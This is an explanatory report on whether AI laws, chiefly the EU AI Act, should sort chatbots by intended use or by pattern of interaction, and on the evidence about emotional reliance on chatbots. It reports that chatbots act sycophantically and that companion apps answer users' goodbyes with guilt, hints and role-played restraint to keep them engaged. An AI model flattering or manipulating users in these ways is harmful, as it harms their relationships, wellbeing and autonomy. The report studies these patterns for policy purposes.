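# Regulating AI by intended use or by pattern of interaction

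## What can an AI law sort systems by?

Most laws on artificial intelligence (AI) divide systems into classes, called risk tiers here, and each tier carries its own duties: a ban, a safety file, a notice to the user, or nothing. A trigger is a fact that places a system in a tier or activates a single duty. In the European Union, the main trigger is the intended purpose, which is the use that a system's maker declares in its instructions, marketing and terms. This works well enough for a tool with one job, but a general-purpose chatbot, a conversational assistant offered for many tasks, gets a single classification for all its uses. The same chatbot can write a spreadsheet formula and console a lonely person, and a law that sorts by purpose classifies it the same way in both cases.

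Emotional reliance means turning to an AI system for comfort and emotional regulation. It is not harmful in itself, but it becomes overreliance when it grows compulsive or exclusive, or when it reduces the person's autonomy. Companion chatbots are sold for a human-like relationship, though each law defines them differently. In *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) compare Australian, Californian and New York rules with OpenAI's own policies. They point out that many of the most dramatic reported harms involved general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, not companion apps. They do not think these cases establish causation in general. But if they are right about which systems were involved, it matters a good deal what triggers a law, because that determines whether anyone has a duty to look for such harms.

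### Risk-based regulation and product safety

Risk-based regulation sets stricter rules for greater risks. The best-known example is the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024. It treats risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and commentators usually describe four levels: unacceptable (banned), high (allowed under heavy duties), limited (mostly duties to inform people) and minimal. Ebers (2024) explains in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that a legislator could instead try to remove all risk, or reduce it until the costs become unbearable. The Act's drafters wanted a balance between risk and cost. A risk-based approach is attractive because regulators have limited staff and can assign them where harm is most likely or most serious.

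Risk-based regulation has known weaknesses, and two of them bear on emotional reliance. It works best on harms that can be counted, and many harms are hard to count. Regulators also tend to assess risk across a whole society, where the average can hide severe harm to a few people. Ebers, whose research was supported by the technology industry association CCIA Europe, concedes both points but still defends the approach.

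Lawmakers must also choose who assesses risk, and when. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) traces the Act's tiers to an abstract assessment that the legislator and the European Commission, the EU's executive, made in advance, although companies must still judge part of the concrete risk themselves. A list drawn up in advance gives legal certainty but can miss risks. Ebers gives the example of robots and AI systems that talk daily with elderly people in care. They may affect mental health, yet they can fall outside the high-risk tier unless they count as medical devices.

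In its April 2021 proposal for the Act, the European Commission justified starting a list of this kind from purpose by noting that existing product safety law already does so. The reasons behind that tradition are easy to reconstruct. The maker of a power drill knows what the drill is for before selling the first one and can write that use down in a manual. An inspector can then compare the manual with the advertisement and the drill, without watching the customers, and hold the maker responsible if the three do not match.

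The Act keeps this logic. The definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page count sales material and public statements as evidence of purpose, along with the instructions and the technical file, so a company cannot easily advertise a use and then disclaim it in the small print. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the rest of the presentation promotes that use.

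Product safety law also considers what customers actually do. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the declared purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists assessing such misuse among a provider's duties, along with defining and documenting the purpose. But that assessment is a duty for high-risk systems, and a system is normally classed as high-risk because of its purpose, so foreseeable misuse adds work for companies already in that tier and brings few new ones into it. Other systems fall under the general product safety rules, which *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) describes as a safety net under which authorities could even recall a system whose foreseeable use posed unacceptable risks.

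Chatbots are hard to sort by intended use because their makers offer them for almost anything. Comforting someone at midnight, for example, is not obviously a misuse. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* sets out two readings of intended purpose. On one, a company that merely fails to prevent a use has not intended it. On the other, a company that lists the use as acceptable has made it part of the product. Both readings concern uses that the Act already classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants.

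Under the EU AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. In the European Commission's example, a company that develops a tool for screening CVs is the provider, and a bank that uses it is the deployer. Private, non-professional use does not make anyone a deployer, so a person who uses a chatbot privately has no duties under the Act. Where a company offers its chatbot directly to the public, there may be no deployer. The EU uses "operator" to cover providers, deployers, importers and others in the supply chain, while US state laws often use it to mean whoever offers the chatbot to the public.

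### Six possible triggers

Purpose is one candidate among several. The examples below are simplified, and some laws combine them.

| Trigger | Plain example | Who holds the information | When it is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Strict duties for a tool that ranks job applicants, none for a spam filter | The provider, who writes it down | Before release |
| Features of the interaction | Regular reminders that a chatbot with a friend's persona is software | The provider, for the design; the provider and the user, for the conversations | Design before release, conversations after |
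| Actual use | A compulsory break after three hours of chat | The provider, in its usage logs | Only after release |
| User numbers | A yearly risk review above a set number of monthly users | The provider; outsiders can estimate | Only after release |
| Computing power or capability | Extra safety tests for models above a set amount of training computation | The model's developer, who may not be the chatbot's provider | Mostly before release |
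| The user's age | No simulated romance with anyone under 18 | The user; the provider has to ask or infer | When a particular person starts using it |

Like a system's purpose, the computing power used to train it is settled early. Developers measure training in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication, and they have a fair idea of the total because they pay for it. The European Commission explains that in the EU, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers from the most advanced models, if training it took more than 10^25 of these operations. Legislators use the count as a stand-in for what they care about, which is what the model can do. Developers can test some of that before release, and users discover the rest. A company that builds a chatbot on another developer's model may not know the count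 or the test results unless that developer shares them.

A law can also sort systems by a specific capability rather than by overall power. According to Fraser and colleagues, Australia's online safety code applies to services of any size that can generate or give access to harmful content. Providers assess how likely their own system is to produce restricted material, and must check users' ages if the risk is high.

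Interaction-based triggers look at how a system converses. One example is a law that Washington State adopted in 2026 and that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, quotes from its definition the phrases "adaptive, human-like responses" and "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". These phrases don't depend on what the company says the product is for, so an all-purpose assistant could qualify. Zweifel-Keegan, who works for an association of privacy professionals, warns that a shop's chatbot built to foster brand loyalty may also fall into the companion category. A provider can check its own design against such a definition before launch, but nobody can know at that point whether one user's chats will turn into a relationship over six months.

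Usage-based triggers come closest to tracking how an individual interacts with a system, but they also need the most information about that person. A log of minutes is easy to keep, but three hours of help with a tax return and three hours of consolation look the same in it. To tell them apart, someone or some program has to examine the conversations, which raises a privacy problem that a purpose-based law avoids. Counting users is less intrusive, but the count can change quickly. ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, and *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) cites an estimate of 100 million monthly users by January 2023. A provider could therefore go from no duties to the heaviest ones within months. A user count also shows only how far a harm might spread, not whether any particular user is in trouble.

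Age is an unusual trigger because it is a fact about the user, who may have reasons to misstate it. According to Fraser and colleagues, OpenAI uses software to predict whether a user is under 18, with age verification for adults wrongly classified as minors. Laws also tend to use age in addition to another trigger. California's companion law, for example, covers chatbots with certain features and adds duties for users who are children.

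A law can use one trigger to determine whether it applies to a chatbot and another to determine when a particular duty starts. In New York, a system's companion features bring it under the law, but one of the provider's duties depends on elapsed time. At the start of a conversation and every three hours after that, the provider must remind users that they are not talking to a human.

### How the EU added models to a law about uses

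The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems almost entirely by use. The Commission had considered mandatory requirements for all AI systems regardless of risk, but rejected them largely to keep compliance costs down. It chose binding rules for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for most others. It intended to keep the high-risk list short, limiting it to systems whose risks had "already materialised" or probably would soon.

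In August 2021, the Future of Life Institute and others warned that the draft AI Act did not address general-purpose AI. The Slovenian presidency of the Council, where the member states negotiate, took up the matter that November, a year before ChatGPT was released. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) disputes the common account that ChatGPT surprised the negotiators and forced them to rewrite the law. Uuk works for the institute, a non-profit that lobbied on this part of the Act, so this is a participant's version, but the dates support it.

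In the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the presidency proposed a new article under which general-purpose systems would have no intended purpose under the Act, and placing one on the market would trigger none of its requirements. Uuk reads this as an early hint that the structure had a gap. The article, written a year before ChatGPT existed, also followed from the purpose test, because if duties depend on a product's purpose, a product without a particular purpose creates none.

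France, which held the presidency next, moved away from that position and pressed for separate treatment of general-purpose AI. On 6 December 2022, the member states adopted a text with some obligations for providers of general-purpose systems (Council of the European Union, *Timeline*). ChatGPT had been released six days earlier, and its effect is clearer in the later negotiations. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed a tiered regime for foundation models, the large models on which developers build many applications. The final deal of December 2023 set baseline duties for all providers of general-purpose models, with lighter duties for open-source releases and stricter ones for models with systemic risk.

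The EU now sorts AI systems mainly by purpose and AI models by capability, using computing power as a proxy for capability. Gstrein and colleagues explain that purpose alone could not place general-purpose AI in a risk category, because such AI is by definition not tied to a specific purpose. Ebers objects that rules for models regulate a technology rather than its applications, which in his view is no longer risk-based regulation. The two views are compatible, since both imply that the rules for models are a different kind of law, added to the original without changing how it works. The amendments of July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027 and left both ways of sorting in place.

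### Two invented systems

The later sections apply each law to the same two products, which makes it easier to compare triggers across jurisdictions. The products and their figures are invented.

System A is a general-purpose assistant that stores details from earlier conversations and uses them in later ones. It has 60 million monthly users in the EU, and its provider used 5 × 10^25 operations to train the underlying model. System B is a companion app with 300,000 monthly users. Its provider built the app on an open-weight model, whose developer lets anyone download the trained parameters, and trained no model itself. Training the open-weight model took 10^24 operations.

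An adult and a 15-year-old might each talk to one of these systems for comfort, three hours a night. The hours alone don't show whether either person relies on it too much, since that also depends largely on what else is in the person's life and whether they could stop.

Either person could be using either system, so there are four cases, and the triggers group them differently. A trigger based on declared purpose treats System B as a companion but not System A, however similar the two conversations are. One based on size would single out System A instead, which has two hundred times as many users and a model at five times the EU's computing threshold, while System B's model is at a tenth of it. Hours of use are identical in all four cases. Age separates the 15-year-old from the adult on both systems. The result is hardest to predict for a trigger based on features of the interaction, because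 whether System A's memory and friendly manner make it a companion depends on a few words in the statute.

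## How does emotional reliance on general-purpose chatbots arise, and how common is it?

Hours of use can't separate emotional reliance from overreliance, so researchers have to look at how a person relies on the chatbot. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) look for signs such as trouble disengaging or habitually handing important judgements over to the system. Affection for an AI alone does not count as overreliance. The paper avoids a threshold based on intensity, because someone would then have to decide how much comfort is too much. It also distinguishes overreliance, which is how a person uses the system, from harm, which is what happens to them as a result, and notes that either can occur without the other.

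Nguyen and colleagues applied these definitions to chats donated by 110 adult users of two companion apps, Character.AI and Replika. After they removed pure role-play, 72 of the 114 transcripts (63.2%) contained at least one of 14 behaviours that they link to overreliance. Two of these behaviours, treating the AI as a genuine companion and sharing one's private life with it, account for 62% of the instances, and neither is compulsive or exclusive. Users said in only five transcripts that they had no need to talk to other people, and the coders found compulsive return in one. Harms linked to the AI appeared in 12 transcripts (10.5%). "Dependency" was one of the most common harms, so overreliance and harm overlap partly because of the coding scheme. The percentages describe volunteers on companion apps, and there is no good way to convert them into a rate for ChatGPT.

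### How reliance builds up

People who download a companion app usually want companionship, whereas users of a general-purpose assistant often find comfort while seeking help with something else. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares the process to a friendship at work: a person asks for help with a tense email, mentions how miserable a colleague has made her, and gets a kind reply. Next time she may start by talking about how she feels. As support, the paper cites an analysis of a Reddit community for AI companionship, where many members had not set out to find a companion. The analysis shows that people can become attached this way, but not how often users do, because members of such a community are by definition already attached.

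Constant availability makes it easier to come to rely on a chatbot for emotional support. A chatbot answers at any hour, including when friends are asleep, at work or dealing with their own troubles, and users need not feel like a burden for asking. Shi and colleagues expect this habit to be harder to break than reliance on a human confidant, because human support starts to look unreliable by comparison. This is plausible, but it rests mostly on argument, because the trials discussed below did not vary when people could reach the chatbot.

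Two trials varied a chatbot's memory of its users and found surprisingly little effect on attachment, though one would expect a chatbot that recalls last week's breakup to create more attachment than one that starts afresh. Shi and colleagues want regulators to cap memory across sessions in emotional conversations. In one of the trials, Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship advice with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some used a version that received summaries of their earlier sessions, some used one that had their answers to an intake survey, and some used one that had no information about them. Feelings of closeness depended more on repeated exposure than on personalisation.

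In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report a longer trial, in which 2,028 British adults took part for four weeks and half the models had access to earlier chats. Participants clearly noticed the memory. It moved them about three points on a 100-point scale towards seeing the AI as a friend, but had no effect on most other outcomes, including emotional and social health. Even without memory, participants rated the friendlier models as more personalised. Neither trial can rule out that storing a year of personal disclosures has different effects from storing a month of them. But on present evidence, the memory of System A, the invented assistant from the previous section, is a weaker reason for concern than how many evenings a person spends with it.

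Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, a habit researchers call sycophancy. Kirk and colleagues suggest this is because developers usually tune models on people's preferences in single, short interactions, where flattery and warmth do well. Sycophancy can damage users' other relationships. Someone who has quarrelled with her sister, for example, may hear from the chatbot that she was right, and then have to face a sister who disagrees. Akbulut and colleagues summarise experiments in which sycophantic advice reduced people's prosocial intentions in such conflicts. Longer exposure seems to affect how people experience company in general, as reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026).

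The best causal evidence concerns chatbots that simulate feelings. Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector, an adjustment to a model's internal activations that pushes its replies in a chosen direction, to make five versions of the same open model. The most relationship-seeking version joked, expressed emotions and claimed experiences of its own, while the least relationship-seeking was cold and formal. Participants talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. Those with a relationship-seeking version reported more sadness when conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100, and felt more understood, by 10 points. They also relied on it more, by almost 3 points.

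Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth and fell at the warmest setting, where the model seems to have put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was slightly less warm than that peak, and models grew warmer between 2023 and 2025. Over the weeks, participants liked the model less but became more distressed at parting from it. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern familiar from research on addiction, and they classed 23% of participants as showing it. By their estimate, one additional person shows the pattern for every 23 who talk to a warm model instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also about emotional matters. They identified the pattern from changes in questionnaire answers over a month, which fall far short of a diagnosis.

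A human-sounding voice is distinct from simulated affection. In a 2025 trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, people had more emotional exchanges with a text chatbot than with either of two voice versions, and the expressive voice did not lead to worse outcomes than the neutral one. The researchers suspect that people disclose more when they type, partly because nobody can overhear them.

Some companion apps also express needs of their own. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) felt responsible for their companion's wellbeing and comforted it. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) point out that these relationships have no natural end, such as someone moving away or changing schools. The user has to end them deliberately, and some Reddit users describe guilt at "abandoning" a companion by deleting it. The paper offers hypotheses about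 harm but does not test them.

Companion apps can put direct pressure on users who say goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues audited farewells in six major companion apps and found, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), that five answered some goodbyes with manipulative tactics, such as guilt, hints that the user would miss something, or role-played physical restraint. These tactics significantly increased engagement in a sample of the general population. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five popular companion apps screen by screen and found that all of them used designs that serve the company at the user's expense. Both studies covered only companion apps, and ChatGPT or Gemini may not treat goodbyes the same way. But people may linger even without prompting. When Kirk and colleagues offered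 participants extra time to say farewell to their model at the end of the month, 44% accepted.

Emotional reliance is rarely visible in a single message. Suppose the adult on System A writes at midnight that her friends are tired of hearing about her divorce, and it replies, "I'm here whenever you want to talk." That is a decent reply, even on the ninetieth night, but by then she may have stopped ringing her friends. Nguyen and colleagues make the same point about safety testing, which mostly checks whether a model refuses a harmful request or whether one answer could facilitate harm. In their transcripts, only 9.8% of users' turns contained any of the 14 behaviours, and five transcripts held 60.7% of those turns. An inspector who drew messages at random would see mostly ordinary talk and could easily miss the few people for whom the pattern had become intense.

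### How common it is

Estimates of the share of people who seek emotional support from AI range from a tenth to more than two thirds. Most of that spread probably comes from differences in how the questions were worded and who answered them.

| Who answered | What the survey counted | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | Using chatbots for companionship | 4% | Nguyen and colleagues |
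| US adults | Using chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| US users of AI | Having turned to AI for emotional support | About 25% | Shi and colleagues |
| UK adults | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support from AI in the past year | 33% | Kirk and colleagues |
| Respondents to a global survey, June 2025 | Using AI for emotional support | 70.5% | Rauh and colleagues |
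| US teenagers | Using chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| US teenagers aged 13 to 17 | Having ever used an AI "companion" | 72% | Rauh and colleagues |

The British survey is the most useful here because it also covered which products people used. Most (68%) named general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, and 5% named AI designed for companionship. Only 8% of the adults used AI for these purposes every week, and 4% every day. So people who seek comfort from an AI typically use a general assistant, and not very often.

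Shi and colleagues estimate that emotional support makes up about 3% of interactions on ChatGPT and Claude, but its distribution across users is very uneven. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, without any human reading them, to find signs such as seeking support or expressing affection. They also collected 4,076 survey replies. Even among some 6,000 very heavy users of the voice mode, most people almost never triggered most of the classifiers. In the top tenth, the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. Over time, the signs stayed about as frequent or became less frequent for most of these users, but became more frequent for a small group. OpenAI employees led the analysis. It covers English-language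 voice conversations from late 2024, so the exact shares may have changed since.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot in a given week. The same share had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With the 800 million weekly users that Rauh and colleagues cite, 0.15% is 1.2 million people and 0.07% is 560,000. These groups may overlap. OpenAI chose the definitions and did the counting itself, and signs this rare are hard to count accurately. The figures also don't establish whether ChatGPT contributed to anyone's crisis, since people in crisis would likely turn to whatever they already use.

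Many young people seem to confide in chatbots. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* (2026) reports on an Ipsos BVA survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland. Nearly half had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot. More respondents found it easy to talk about mental health and personal issues with a chatbot (51%) than with a psychologist (37%), but fewer than with friends (68%) or parents (61%).

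In June 2026, a French survey by YouGov for the European think tank interface asked 970 children aged 11 to 17 about both general-purpose AI and AI companions. Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, reports that 40% of the 11- and 12-year-olds used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, while 16% regularly used AI companions. Of the children in that age group who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it. Users of companions more often felt that they spent too much time on the tool (59%) than users of general-purpose AI did (45%). A rule that covered only companions would still miss a large group of teenagers who feel they spend too much time on a general-purpose assistant.

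The survey also found that 50% of regular companion app users had negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all the teenagers surveyed. Galissaire warns against concluding that the apps cause this difference, because unhappy teenagers may be more likely to seek out a companion.

### What the trials can say about cause

That warning applies to most of the early evidence, including the best-known study. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal, non-personal or open topics. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot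 were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use.

Participants chose how much time to spend with ChatGPT, so this result doesn't prove that heavy use does damage. Someone having a bad month may have talked to ChatGPT more because of it, and the researchers' adjustment for loneliness at the start removes only part of that problem. The average participant spent just over five minutes a day and the heaviest user under half an hour, far less than three hours a night. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain why participants on average ended slightly less lonely and slightly less sociable than they began.

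Topics were randomised, so comparisons between them are more reliable. People assigned personal topics ended the trial slightly lonelier than those with open topics, but less emotionally dependent. Among heavy users, non-personal conversation was associated with greater dependence. Shi and colleagues later reported how preferences changed, apparently in the same trial. After four weeks of personal conversations, participants' preference for discussing personal issues with a human had fallen by 10.3% and their preference for an AI had risen by 11.6%. Open topics produced smaller shifts, and non-personal topics almost none. This is decent evidence that personal conversation with a general assistant changes whom people say they would turn to. However, it doesn't come from a second, independent trial, and a stated preference doesn't show that people stopped calling their friends.

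In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 active ChatGPT users in the US and blocked their access to more than thirty AI assistants, for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group, a small effect, and those participants also met more people in person. Two weeks after the block ended, the difference in loneliness was still there among the 442 participants who answered a follow-up. Mood and general wellbeing did not change measurably during the two weeks.

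This is the clearest causal result for general assistants, but an odd one for a debate about emotional reliance, because most people in the trial did not use AI mainly for emotional support. About four fifths had used AI for social purposes at some point, but about 84% used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Participants seem to have changed whom they asked for help. In 7.7% of the written answers, they described going to friends, family or colleagues with questions they would otherwise have put to an AI. If that explanation is right, a chatbot can make people slightly lonelier by answering practical questions they would otherwise have asked other people, and rules about simulated affection would not prevent this.

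The effect in this trial did not depend on how long people used AI each day, although those who had held an account for longer benefited more from the break. The finding on daily use is in tension with the correlation in the 2025 trial, and with any rule based on minutes of use. The results call for caution because participants knew which group they were in and may have answered accordingly. Everyone had also agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, so the people who rely on it most may never have signed up.

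The longest follow-up of companion app users comes from *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the app intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship and disclose more to it a year later. Sustained engagement was associated with lower wellbeing, and time spent with other people in person accounted for most of the link. The associations are small, and nearly two thirds of the original group had dropped out. The study also measured in-person contact and final wellbeing in the same survey, so it can't show whether less company lowered people's wellbeing or unhappy people withdrew. The results agree with the deactivation trial, but they can't establish a cause on their own because users weren't assigned to different levels of use.

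In the British trial, warm models lifted people's mood straight after a conversation, but the lift shrank over the month and the models had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional matters ended up very slightly worse off emotionally than people who discussed politics. However, they were no worse off than people in a separate study who had talked to the AI only once, while the politics group was better off than those people. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect a missed benefit more than a direct harm, although participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

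Interviews give a more favourable picture. The young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) said that romantic companions understood them, helped them through exams and the end of a friendship, and supported them between therapy sessions. One man said his companion helped him manage stress so well that he stopped taking medication and left therapy. He evidently considered this a success, but a psychiatrist might not, and an interview can't establish whether it was.

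*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a 21-day trial that casts doubt on the language of addiction. In the trial, 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after it ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This suggests that chatting daily with a companion is not enough to make the average user addicted. Companions may still be dangerous for the most vulnerable people, who are at the centre of the lawsuits and may be too few to show up in the average results of a trial this size.

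### The lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide. His mother sued in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary of her allegations, he had formed a strong attachment to a Character.AI persona, which he saw as a romantic partner, and had withdrawn from his life offline. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families, leaving unresolved whether the chatbot caused his death. Character.AI would still be easy to classify under a law that regulates AI by intended use, because the company offers characters for people to talk to and form relationships with.

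Adam Raine died by suicide at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In US Senate testimony cited by Shi and colleagues, his family said the chatbot had presented itself as the confidant who knew him better than his own brother did. By their account, several of the mechanisms above were at work in a product that nobody had sold as a companion. The family sued in August 2025 (*Raine v. OpenAI*). In its answer that November, OpenAI denied having caused the death and argued, among other defences, that the use had been unintended and unforeseeable. Whether or not that defence succeeds, a law based on intended use would have done little to regulate these conversations beforehand, because such use was unintended. Companies releasing chatbots now would find it harder to argue that such use is unforeseeable, given the surveys and OpenAI's own weekly estimates.

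## Which risk tier does the EU AI Act give a general-purpose chatbot?

As of December 2026, a general-purpose chatbot normally falls in the AI Act's limited-risk tier, also called "transparency risk". Its provider must make sure users know they are talking to an AI system, and the tier's rules require little else. Companion apps normally fall in the same tier. In its published answers to companies' questions, the European Commission lists "AI social companions", chatbots and deepfakes as examples.

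Two other parts of the Act could put a general-purpose chatbot in a stricter tier. Article 6 defines the high-risk tier, and whether a system falls into it depends almost entirely on what the provider declares. Article 5 bans some practices, and its wording also covers a system's effects on people, whatever its provider intended. The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply in addition to the tiers and have different triggers.

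### Companionship is not on the high-risk list

Classification starts from a system's intended purpose, which under Article 3(12) includes the "specific context and conditions" of use. The amendments of July 2026 did not change this definition or the definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse in Article 3(13), as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

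The provider then compares the system's purpose with two lists. One is in Annex III, which Article 6(2) refers to. It names eight sensitive areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement, and a few specific uses within each. The European Commission stresses that the system must match one of these uses, not just work in a sensitive area. Software that scores exams is therefore high-risk, while a program that plans the same school's timetable would not be.

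Annex III does not list companionship or emotional support as a high-risk use. A company can therefore advertise an app as a devoted girlfriend, document that purpose truthfully and still stay out of the high-risk tier. This matters for any criticism of sorting by purpose, because the method works as designed here and the gap is in the list. Saar's *Deathly Chatbots under the AI Act* reaches the same result for Character.AI. Annex III sorts mainly by sector, so a chatbot that talks to a lonely teenager for months is not high-risk, although one that talks to job applicants may be.

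A general-purpose chatbot could still be high-risk if its provider intends it for emotion recognition, which Annex III covers. Article 3(39) limits this category to systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data from the technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics. Typed messages would not ordinarily count as biometric data, but a voice companion might be covered if its provider advertises that it can detect from a user's voice when they are upset. This distinction would be odd, because people in the 2025 trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had more emotional exchanges by text than by voice.

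The other list is in Annex I, which contains the EU's safety laws for products such as medical devices. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and an outside body has to check the product before sale. The July 2026 amendments, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, tied this rule more closely to purpose. According to a recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the provider must intend the safety function, and functions that only assist the user or add convenience don't count. A chatbot therefore isn't high-risk just because it is built into a regulated product.

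### The medical-device route

When people use a chatbot as a therapist, the relevant product law is the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Its central test closely resembles Article 3(12) of the AI Act. *The therapeutic caveat*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, quotes the regulation's definition, under which a device's intended purpose follows from the manufacturer's label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation.

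According to the Future of Life Institute, software has a medical purpose if its maker intends it for assessing, monitoring and managing depression, but not if the maker intends it for "life-style and well-being purposes". The two kinds of product can look much alike, because a depression app may consist of mood questionnaires, exercises and videos that a wellness app could also offer. The medical purpose need not be the only one, so a general assistant could in principle qualify as a medical device if its provider also promoted it for treating anxiety. However, general-purpose software does not become a medical device just because a hospital uses it, and there seems to be no reason why use at home would count for more.

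A chatbot that does count as a medical device will usually be high-risk. Makers can certify devices in the lowest class themselves, but *The therapeutic caveat* calls it highly unlikely that a therapeutic system able to influence its users would be in that class. Devices in the higher classes need approval from an outside body, which is the remaining condition for high-risk status in Article 6(1).

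This gives companies a reason to avoid making medical claims. A company that runs a clinical trial and announces that its chatbot relieves depression must comply with the medical-device rules and, from August 2028, the AI Act's high-risk duties. A competitor whose chatbot has much the same conversations can avoid both by marketing it as "someone to talk to".

### Can a foreseeable use make a chatbot high-risk?

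Under the plain text of the Act, foreseeable misuse can't move a general-purpose chatbot into the high-risk tier, because such misuse lies outside the chatbot's intended purpose and only adds duties for systems already in that tier.

The draft guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026 complicate this for systems whose sales material, terms and technical documents present them as useful for almost anything. If those documents don't consistently limit the system's application or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the intended purpose as including those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Foreseeability would then help to decide the tier, but only as a reason to presume that the provider intended those uses. The provider could avoid the presumption by stating clear and concrete limits in all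 its materials.

Commentators disagree about what this means for tools like ChatGPT. Smith (2026) takes the view in the title of *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*, and expects the passage to upset some people's assumptions about general assistants. The law firm Gowling WLG draws the milder conclusion that providers of multi-purpose systems must describe the different uses. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) combines two positions that are hard to reconcile. The firm argues that the user of a general assistant defines its purpose, so a company that uses one to rank job applicants may take over the provider's duties under Article 25. But the firm also finds that the draft effectively presumes broadly marketed assistants to be high-risk, and that providers may struggle to rebut this.

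Article 25 gives some support to the milder reading. It has a rule for anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The legislator evidently expected some general-purpose systems not to be high-risk. On Smith's reading, the rule would apply only to assistants whose providers had carefully excluded every high-risk use, which is possible but would make the rule oddly narrow.

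A provider might also try the exemption in Article 6(3), which removes some Annex III systems from the high-risk tier, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare an assessment that a human then reviews. DLA Piper notes that the exemption never covers systems that profile people. A provider that offers an assistant for everything would have trouble showing that the assistant performs only a narrow task.

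This dispute matters less for emotional reliance, because the passage covers only uses that are already on the list. System A's tier may rise if an employer will foreseeably use it to rank applicants, but not if a million people will foreseeably confide in it, because confiding is not a listed use.

The Act's high-risk rules could still cover emotional reliance indirectly. If System A became high-risk because its provider had failed to exclude recruitment, the provider would need a risk management system that also covers foreseeable misuse. Someone could argue that this includes people relying on the assistant too heavily. The provider would answer that its duties concern only recruitment. Neither side has a court ruling to cite, and it would be strange for emotional reliance to come under these rules because of a recruitment use.

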